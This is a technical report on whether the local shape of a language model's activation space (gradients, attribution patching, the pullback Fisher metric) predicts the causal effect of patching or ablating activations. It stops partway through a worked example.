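# Does the local shape of a language model's activation space predict which activations matter?

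## What is meant by shape, sensitivity and causal importance

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Each of its layers turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. These intermediate lists, called activations, hold what the model has computed about the text so far. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, want to know which activations matter, meaning which ones would change the prediction if they were removed.

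The direct way to find out whether an activation matters is to change it and run the rest of the model again. Doing this thoroughly takes a lot of compute, because a model has many activations and each can change in many ways. Looking only at small changes around an activation would take less. On this approach, an activation seems important if a small change to it moves the prediction, and unimportant if no small change has any effect. It isn't obvious that this inference is sound, and testing it requires clear definitions, because papers use "geometry", "sensitivity" and "importance" for several different quantities.

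### From prompt to prediction

A model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in" should continue with "Rome". It splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a table. All these vectors have the same number of entries. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) examines open models including Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, 24 layers and vectors of 896 entries, and OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. Nearly all the experiments on this report's question use open models with at most about 9 billion parameters.

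Almost every current language model is a transformer, and in a transformer each token position keeps one running vector from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for it. A layer never overwrites this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write in roughly this form for position $i$ and layer $l$:

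$$h_i^{\text{mid}} = h_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^{l} = h_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(h_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each of which computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors and multiplies it by a matrix. This is how information about "Colosseum" can reach the position of "in", from which the model predicts the next token. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

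After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits $z_t$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

The residual stream is the only channel between layers and between positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Its individual entries have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The literature is therefore mostly about directions in the space and seldom about single entries. Modern models rescale the residual stream vector to a standard size before each block uses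 it. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction therefore does not affect what the next block computes, although it does reduce the relative weight of whatever later blocks add.

For a fixed prompt, layer and position, let $h$ be the activation vector. The rest of the model is a function $f$ from that vector to the output. If another vector $x$ of the same dimension replaces $h$, the model outputs $f(x)$. The function is defined even for vectors that no text would produce.

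### Replacing an activation

Activation patching replaces $h$ with an activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the Colosseum prompt. The model first runs on "The Louvre is in", and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", but the saved activation overwrites the current one at one chosen place, and the later layers compute from the result. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation at that place carries information about the landmark, and the later layers depend on it. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the reverse procedure, which restores a saved activation to a run on an altered prompt and checks whether the original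 answer returns. Ablation, a related method, removes all or part of an activation by setting it to a neutral value.

The causal importance of an activation is the change in output that such a replacement produces:

$$I(h \to \tilde h) = \text{diff}\big(f(h), f(\tilde h)\big)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the replacement and "diff" is some measure of change. Both have to be chosen, and neither choice is innocent.

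| Replacement | What goes in place of the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average activation over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample | The activation from a randomly drawn prompt |
| Counterfactual | The activation from a closely matched prompt, such as "The Louvre is in" |
| Noise | The activation from a run on a noisy version of the same prompt |
| Optimal | The single constant vector that does the least damage on average |

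The Louvre prompt changes the landmark, but it is still in English and still states where something is. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and keeps the landmark. An activation that holds only the language of the text would therefore appear important when patched from the Italian prompt and irrelevant when patched from the Louvre prompt. A zero vector removes both kinds of information. Since all components share one stream, zeroing even an irrelevant one can also give later layers inputs unlike any they had in training, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out. A mean disrupts later layers less, because it is closer to what they usually receive.

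Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from replacing an activation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that the later layers needed. Spoofing happens when the replacement adds information of its own. The replacement may resemble the activation of a quite different prompt, or it may clash with the rest of the stream in a way that never happened in training. Only damage from deletion is evidence that the original activation mattered. To limit spoofing, they use the constant in the last row of the table, which keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones over a set of prompts. They prove that no other replacement carrying no information about the prompt can do less damage. The expected damage from a random replacement independent of the prompt is an average of the damage from different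 constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any extra damage from a zero or random activation must therefore come from spoofing.

KL divergence, $\sum_t p_t \log (p_t / p'_t)$, compares the whole output distribution before and after the replacement. It is sensitive to any change in that distribution, including changes unrelated to Rome. The loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next, so it doesn't change when a patch only moves probability among wrong answers. The difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" measures the choice between those two answers but doesn't detect a change that raises both logits equally. Probabilities are awkward to use because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Janiak and colleagues use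 the ordinary distance between the final residual vectors instead of comparing logits. This distance can also reflect changes that barely affect the prediction.

The same activation can look flat on one measure and steep on another. Once the probability of "Rome" is close to 1, its log-probability can barely rise, but its logit can keep rising.

Importance also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Suppose two components each supply the answer "Rome" and either one is enough. Replacing only one of them changes nothing, but replacing both would remove the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate and mention backup components in real transformers that behave this way. A null result from a single patch therefore shows only that the model can do without that activation while everything else stays intact.

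### Three things called geometry

When a paper speaks of the geometry of a language model, it may mean the shape of the cloud of activations. Run a model on a thousand sentences, save the activation at one layer for each, and the result is a thousand points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, list the properties that researchers usually compute from such points: how similar they are to one another, how many dimensions they fill, how much their paths curve from one layer or token to the next, and how evenly they spread in all directions. A common measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

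$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the cloud along its $i$-th principal axis. A cloud that spreads equally along ten axes and not at all along the others has a participation ratio of 10; if one axis dominates, the ratio falls towards 1.

Another meaning is the shape of the function $f$, from activation to output. Here the points stay where they are, and what counts is how quickly the output changes as one moves away from a point. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. A small step $\alpha v$ from $h$ then changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give the corresponding formula for the output distribution:

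$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top \big(\text{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) J$$

The matrix $G$ is the pullback Fisher metric. There is no linear term in $\alpha$ because KL divergence is zero when nothing moves and is never negative. Local sensitivity is this rate of change at a given activation in a given direction. The function is flat where local sensitivity is low and steep where it is high. At a single activation, the function can be flat in nearly every direction and steep in a few.

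The third meaning comes from the theory of training and concerns the space of the model's weights. Here "flat" means that the training loss hardly rises when all the weights shift a little. Researchers have long asked whether models that end training in flat regions do better on new data. This flatness is a property of the whole model, averaged over its data, so it has no direct bearing on which activation matters on a given prompt, where the weights are fixed and only one activation vector changes.

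Whether shape predicts importance is mainly a question about the function $f$. The shape of the cloud is an attractive stand-in because measuring it requires only saved activations, but it can completely fail to show which activations affect the output. For example, suppose activations have only two entries, $x$ and $y$, where $x$ varies across prompts with a spread of 5 and $y$ with a spread of 0.1, and the output is $10y$. The cloud is a long thin ellipse along the $x$ axis, so anyone looking at it would pick out $x$ as the main entry, even though the output doesn't depend on $x$ at all. Haim and McNamee make the general point that a researcher can find structure in the activations that plays no part in how the model forms its predictions.

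### Features, dictionaries and contrasts

Most work on directions assumes that activations are sums of features. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a person could name, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ and the activation is $\sum_i x_i w_i$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the given input. The paper offers no settled definition of a feature, and the field still has none.

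Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly. For example, three features in a plane can point 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, with strength 1, the reading along each of the other two is −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero removes this error. When two are active together, each with strength 1, both of their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. The remaining error is called interference, and superposition works as long as features are rarely active at the same time.

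Under superposition, features can't be read off an activation's individual entries, so researchers estimate the features' directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, usually many more than the activation has entries, and approximates each activation as $h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$, with all but a few of the $a_i$ equal to zero. A contrastive direction is much simpler to compute, since it is the difference between the mean activation on prompts that show a concept and the mean on prompts that don't. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations during a run to change what the model writes.

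Both methods find directions from the cloud of activations without using the function $f$. A standard SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and a difference of means subtracts the mean of one group of points from that of another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the network may not use a feature even when people can describe it well.

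### Two questions in one

The claim that local shape predicts importance contains two claims, and the evidence for them is different.

One question is whether an individual activation is unimportant if the output is flat around it. It may still be important, because a slope describes an arbitrarily small step, whereas patching and ablation move the activation a long way. Li and Janson call gradient-based measures of importance "inherently local" for this reason. The slope predicts the effect of the larger move when $f$ is close to a straight line between $h$ and its replacement $\tilde h$, since then $f(\tilde h) - f(h) \approx J(\tilde h - h)$. But the output may be flat at a point even though a large change to the activation would alter it strongly, which is known as saturation. Janiak and colleagues describe stable regions, or plateaus, around real activations.

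The other claim is that if the output is steep along a direction, the model uses that direction. For a model to use a direction, real activations must differ along it from one prompt to the next, and erasing those differences must change the output. Steepness alone doesn't establish this, because $f$ is also defined for vectors that no text produces and can be steep along a direction in which real activations never move. Steepness also measures only the size of the change in output, not its content, so a direction labelled "refusal" might be steep but push the model towards unrelated words.

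The spread of the activations matters as much as the slope. If the output in the two-entry example were $x + 10y$, it would be ten times as steep along $y$ as along $x$. But $x$ has a spread of 5 and $y$ a spread of 0.1, so differences in $x$ would typically change the output by about 5 and differences in $y$ by about 1.

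## Slope at a point compared with the effect of removing an activation

The two-entry example estimated the effect of each entry by multiplying a slope by a distance. The same product, taken over a whole vector, is the cheapest estimate of what an ablation or a patch would do. Let $m$ be a single number derived from the model's output, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Its gradient $\nabla m(h)$ lists the slope of $m$ along every entry of the activation $h$. When $\tilde h$ replaces $h$, a Taylor expansion gives

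$$m(\tilde h) - m(h) = \nabla m(h)\cdot(\tilde h - h) + \tfrac12\,(\tilde h - h)^\top H\,(\tilde h - h) + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. Dropping everything after the first term leaves the first-order estimate: gradient times (replacement minus original). For an ablation to zero it is simply $-\nabla m(h)\cdot h$.

Where $m$ curves between $h$ and $\tilde h$, the error in the gradient estimate depends on the distance between them. Halving the distance halves the estimate but cuts the leading error term to a quarter, so the gradient is reliable for small enough steps. Patches and ablations are rarely that small. The method also needs $m$ to have a nonzero gradient at $h$, so it doesn't work for KL divergence from the original output, which has zero gradient there.

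### A curve that is flat at both ends

A single number $h$ can stand in for the activation vector. Let the output be

$$f(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(h - 0.5)}}$$

This S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, rises from 0.007 at $h=0$ to 0.993 at $h=1$, with about nine tenths of the rise between $h=0.2$ and $h=0.8$. Suppose an ablation sets $h$ to 0.

| Starting point | Slope there | Estimated drop | True drop |
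|---|---|---|---|
| $h=1$ | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.987 |
| $h=0.5$ | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.493 |

At $h=1$, the estimate is about 15 times too small because the curve has saturated. At $h=0.5$, it is 2.5 times too large and exceeds the largest possible drop, since $f$ starts at 0.5 there and never goes below 0. Ranking the two activations by estimated effect would put the one at 0.5 ahead by a factor of 19, although removing the one at 1 reduces $f$ twice as much.

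Both errors come from assuming that the slope at the start holds all the way. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to explain predictions from inputs, averages the slope along the straight path instead:

$$(\tilde h - h)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(h + t(\tilde h - h)\big)\,dt = m(\tilde h) - m(h)$$

The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, one samples the slope at a few points. On the path from 1 to 0, the slopes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.18, 1.05, 2.5, 1.05 and 0.18. Their average is 0.99, which is also the estimated drop because the path has length 1.

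Sampling those slopes requires running the rest of the model from each intermediate value, while a single run from $h=0$ would give the true drop directly. For one activation, integrated gradients therefore take more computation than the patch they approximate. Gradients save computation only when one backward pass computes them for many activations.

### One backward pass for every component

Full patching needs a separate run for each activation it tests, so testing every activation in a large model is impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AtP* with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A neuron here is one entry of the intermediate vector inside an MLP block. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, instead uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during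 training, to get the slope at every activation in one backward pass. It runs the model once on each of the two prompts, saves all the activations, and multiplies each slope by the difference in that activation between the prompts. The two runs and the backward pass are enough to score every component for that pair of prompts.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one of their prompt pairs, the model has to name the country Barcelona is in, and the counterfactual prompt uses Beijing instead. They measured each component's true effect with full patching, as the change in the log-probability of the right token. They then checked components in the order of each method's estimates and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than any other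 method they tried, including methods that patch random subsets or blocks of components together. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of text, where the replacement differs from the original in every respect.

Attribution patching's worst misses had two causes, the first of which was saturated attention. A head's attention weights come from a softmax over scores, and each score measures the match between a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at an earlier one. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of its score, so the curve above describes this case almost exactly. A head that attends almost entirely to one position is on the flat top of the curve, where the gradient gives an estimate near zero even for a patch that would move the head's attention elsewhere. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low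 were queries and keys in such heads. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause was cancellation, which happens when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is only +0.1. Kramár and colleagues counter this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Of the three worst neuron misses that this corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation,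 but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so the correction helps less when effects are averaged over many prompts.

The method with both corrections is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested only how well it ranks components, and they present no evidence on whether the estimated effect sizes match the true ones. They worked with small components, such as neurons and parts of attention heads. For whole layers they advise ordinary patching, because a larger change is more likely to leave the range in which the model behaves linearly. That advice matters for the residual stream, where replacing one activation replaces everything the model has computed at that position.

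Researchers who look for circuits, the small subnetworks behind particular behaviours, often score connections between components. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives the edge attribution patching score as the change in the sending component's output times the slope of the metric at the receiving component's input. A common variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this is done because of saturation, where a slope taken at a flat point underestimates a connection that may be causally important. EAP-IG moves the token vectors at the bottom of the model from one prompt to the other, which shifts every component at once, so each backward pass gives slopes for all of them. However, the resulting score is no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of a patch exactly, because a patch changes only one component,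 while these slopes are taken as the others change too.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effect sizes on 14 model-task combinations, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the names task, the prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt swaps a name. In the facts task, the counterfactual prompt has a random token in the third position. Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of the true effects. They ran integrated gradients separately for each component, so the theorem applies.

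They also tried adding the second-order term from the Taylor expansion. A further backward pass gives the product of $H$ with the step $\tilde h - h$, so the whole matrix isn't needed. A multi-step version splits the replacement into five shorter steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at each. On the sigmoid, adding the second-order term once at $h=1$ raises the estimated drop from 0.066 to 0.39, and using five steps raises it to 0.994.

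| Model and task | First-order estimate | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
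| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

On the names task in three of the models, the plain gradient estimate is off by 15 to 20 per cent of the range, and following the path from the original activation to its replacement removes most of that error. In Pythia-410M, the replacement is so far from the original that a single second-order step overshoots and doubles the error. On the facts task, every method leaves a large error.

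The errors that remain at ten points are odd. Integrated gradients must converge on the true effect with enough points, so adding points should remove these errors. But on Pythia-410M's names task, the error was still about 19 per cent at roughly forty points. Using too few points can't fully explain that error, and the gradient calculation and the patch may also differ in some other way. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the facts rows are weak evidence about how curved the model's response is.

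The order of the estimates is often more accurate than their size. The rank correlation between estimated and true effects (Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders) went from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B's facts task, even though the estimates on that task were off by half the range. On GPT-2's names task, attribution patching found 95 per cent of the 20 most important heads, but a missed head could still matter to someone reconstructing the circuit. One head in the fifth layer, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

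Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component and little to the component's own nonlinearity. In the models they examined, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). The main correction from Kramár and colleagues is local, but it applies to queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax. Zhang and Wang scored whole heads and MLP neurons and did not run AtP\* on their benchmark, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

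They also propose a warning signal, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components and caught 89 per cent of those with errors above one half, though only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. The signal can fail because the second-order term, like the first, depends only on the function's shape near one point. For the sigmoid, the signal is about 5 at $h=1$, a clear warning. At $h=0.5$, the midpoint of the curve, the second derivative is zero, so the signal is zero too, although the estimate there is 2.5 times too large.

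Other recent methods change the slopes or check them against real patches. *RelP* (2025) replaces the slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a prediction among its causes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a sample of components exactly, for instance 256 MLP neurons per layer in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and uses the errors to correct the remaining estimates. Patching is also an imperfect measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching results include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

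### Training a dictionary with gradients

Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue, because standard training penalises the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, regardless of how the difference affects the output. To test whether distance is a reasonable guide to that effect, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors of various lengths to activations in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the loss. Length correlated only weakly with this change, and vectors of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude depending on their direction. The first-order estimate correlated more strongly with the change, especially in later layers and for smaller perturbations.

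This supports using gradients for small changes, where theory expects them to work. Olmo and colleagues wanted to predict the effect of an autoencoder's errors, which are at the small end of the perturbations they tried. Their experiment does not cover removing an activation altogether, which is a much larger change. They note that if the output is flat in a region around each real activation, as other work on GPT-2 indicates, the slope there may be of little use for predicting what happens outside that region.

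They then built the gradient into the autoencoder. A standard "TopK" autoencoder computes a strength $z_i$ for every direction $d_i$ in its dictionary and keeps only the $k$ largest. The gradient version, the g-SAE, keeps the $k$ directions with the largest values of

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \big|\, d_i \cdot \nabla L(h) \,\big|$$

where $L$ is the model's loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if one switched the direction off. The training objective remains reconstruction, but training now updates mainly the directions to which the loss is sensitive.

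At layer 7 of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the g-SAE reconstructed activations about as accurately as the TopK version, and running the model on the g-SAE's reconstructions raised the loss slightly less. With 32 directions active at a time, 34 per cent of the g-SAE's dictionary was permanently unused, against 43 per cent for TopK. The g-SAE had a larger advantage in steering. For each direction, Olmo and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it points towards, then added the direction to activations in arbitrary texts. On average, the g-SAE's directions raised the probability of their own tokens over five times as much as TopK's did, and they disturbed other tokens less. Three human raters who did not know which autoencoder a direction came from found the two dictionaries similarly easy to interpret.

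The best directions in both dictionaries steered about equally well. The average differed because the g-SAE had fewer directions that did nothing when added. Gradients therefore seem useful for excluding directions that have no effect, at least in one small model from 2019. But even if adding a direction changes the output, the model may not normally use that direction.

### Steep directions that the model does not use

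Subspace patching copies only part of an activation from one run to another. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h + (v\cdot\tilde h - v\cdot h)\,v$$

so everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch changes the output as intended. If the search succeeds, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the relevant information along $v$.

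In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network with three hidden units in which this conclusion fails. On input $x$ the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant. It has the steepest slope of the three, but it is zero on every input, so it never contributes to the output.

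Now let $v$ point halfway between the first two units, and patch along $v$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. The two activations differ along $v$ because of the first unit, but the patch spreads this difference across both units, giving $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had copied the signal itself, even though neither unit in $v$ contributes to the output in normal operation. The first-order estimate for a swap of the whole activation correctly gives the second unit an effect of zero, because it multiplies that unit's slope of 2 by a difference of zero.

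Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the names task. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified attention heads that pass on whether the repeated name comes first or second. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the heads that write this signal and those that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that block that appeared to carry the signal. The table gives the percentage reduction in the model's preference, measured in logits, for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

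| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

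An MLP block has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, the block's second matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the intermediate activation have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues still found a working direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which is evidence against the idea that the block had learned to carry the signal.

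The last row of the table is evidence in favour of slopes. Makelov and colleagues found that direction by taking the gradient of the attention scores in the heads that read the signal. Real activations differed clearly along it depending on which name came first, and it was close to the direction DAS found in the residual stream (a cosine similarity of 0.78, where random directions would give about 0.03). The slope therefore led to a direction the model uses. But the researchers already knew which heads to differentiate, and the map from the residual stream to attention scores is nearly linear, so a local slope still holds far from the point where it was measured.

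In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that made it put a landmark in the wrong city. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of those directions. This may explain why ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are approximately equivalent to intervening along a single direction, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant path.

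Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that real activations vary in whatever directions earlier layers write to, and nothing keeps those directions from overlapping with ones that later layers ignore. A faithful representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, and losing some of the effect when that part is removed does not prove a fault.

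Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, or 20 per cent of the full change. The test therefore appears to reject a correct direction. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling it would make the result worse, but at length 1 the patched output is the full 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 once its disconnected part is removed and the remainder is rescaled. With only one output, every direction has the same connected part, so the rescaled test can't separate good directions from bad in this network. The general point about geometry still holds, but the 20 per cent figure isn't evidence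 for it.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, in a model that gets about 92 per cent of the examples right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50 per cent reduction in preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 favours the right name by 3.5 logits on average, or odds of about 33 to 1, and cutting that preference by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the low flip rate, noting that several components usually share a signal, so three with this effect would change the prediction. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the landmark experiment, in which DAS trained on a single pair of facts and had no others to generalise to, so it could have found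 a direction that merely forces one answer.

The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they got flip rates of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They also agree with Makelov and colleagues that such directions will be common in MLP blocks, but the groups disagree about whether to call them discoveries about the network or artefacts of the method. If importance means the effect of swapping in an activation from another real prompt, the whole-MLP result answers the question for this task, because the swap left the model slightly more confident in the right name. The block could still contain two real signals that cancel, which Makelov and colleagues concede is possible but think is unlikely to be widespread.

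Later work has mostly attributed the problem to interventions that push a model into states it would not reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds such states across a wide range of methods and shows in synthetic examples that they can activate hidden pathways while appearing to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Limiting the size of the edit does not prevent this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations, so it can activate a dormant path while staying within the normal scale. One safeguard is to compare the effect of patching the direction with that of swapping the whole activation, which leaves dormant parts dormant. A larger effect from the direction is a reason for suspicion but not proof of a dormant path, since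 the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the whole swap (140.7 against 123.6 per cent).

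## How sensitivity is spread across directions

Attribution patching doesn't work with KL divergence because its gradient is zero at the original activation. Measuring the local sensitivity of the whole output distribution therefore requires second derivatives. These form the matrix $G$, the pullback Fisher metric, given without a derivation in the first section.

### From logits to the metric

Suppose that a step $\delta$ away from the activation $h$ changes the logit of each token $t$ by $\Delta z_t$. Putting the new probabilities into the definition of KL divergence gives, with no approximation,

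$$\text{KL} = \log \sum_t p_t e^{\Delta z_t} - \sum_t p_t \Delta z_t$$

For small changes the first-order terms cancel. What remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \text{Var}_p(\Delta z) = \tfrac12\, \Delta z^\top F\, \Delta z, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be. Changes to the logits of very improbable tokens hardly count. Since $\Delta z \approx J\delta$ for a small step, the result is

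$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

"Pullback" means that $G$ takes a measure of distance between outputs and expresses it in terms of the activations that produce them.

$G$ leaves out the curvature of the network's map from activation to logits. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is correct because the KL divergence has zero gradient at the original activation, so the map's curvature contributes nothing to the second derivatives. The curvature enters only at third order, so it matters for longer steps.

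$G$ has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as the activation has entries. A step of length $\alpha$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ produces a KL divergence of about $\alpha^2\lambda/2$. Along any other direction $v$ of length 1, the sensitivity $v^\top G v$ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and its expected value for a random direction is their unweighted average. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, derives the same metric for the last layer, where $J$ is the unembedding matrix. Zhang cautions that the directions with large eigenvalues matter to the prediction at a particular activation but need not match directions that have a meaning across many texts.

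Liu and colleagues score each token in a prompt by how far a small change to its embedding can push the final vector along the steepest direction at the last layer. In tests that remove tokens, this score and a related one for the model's confidence did better than established gradient-based scores in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is some evidence that local sensitivity tracks the effect of removing a token, although the tests compared these scores only with other gradient methods.

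### A confident prediction flattens everything around it

Consider an activation with two entries and a model that chooses between two tokens, A and B. Moving one unit along the first entry raises the logit of A relative to B by 3, and moving one unit along the second raises it by 0.1. With two outcomes the variance of the logit changes is $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the logit difference, so for a slope $s$ and a step $\alpha$

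$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, p(1-p)\, s^2 \alpha^2$$

A step of 0.2 then gives these predictions:

| Probability of A | Along the first entry | Along the second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.00005 |
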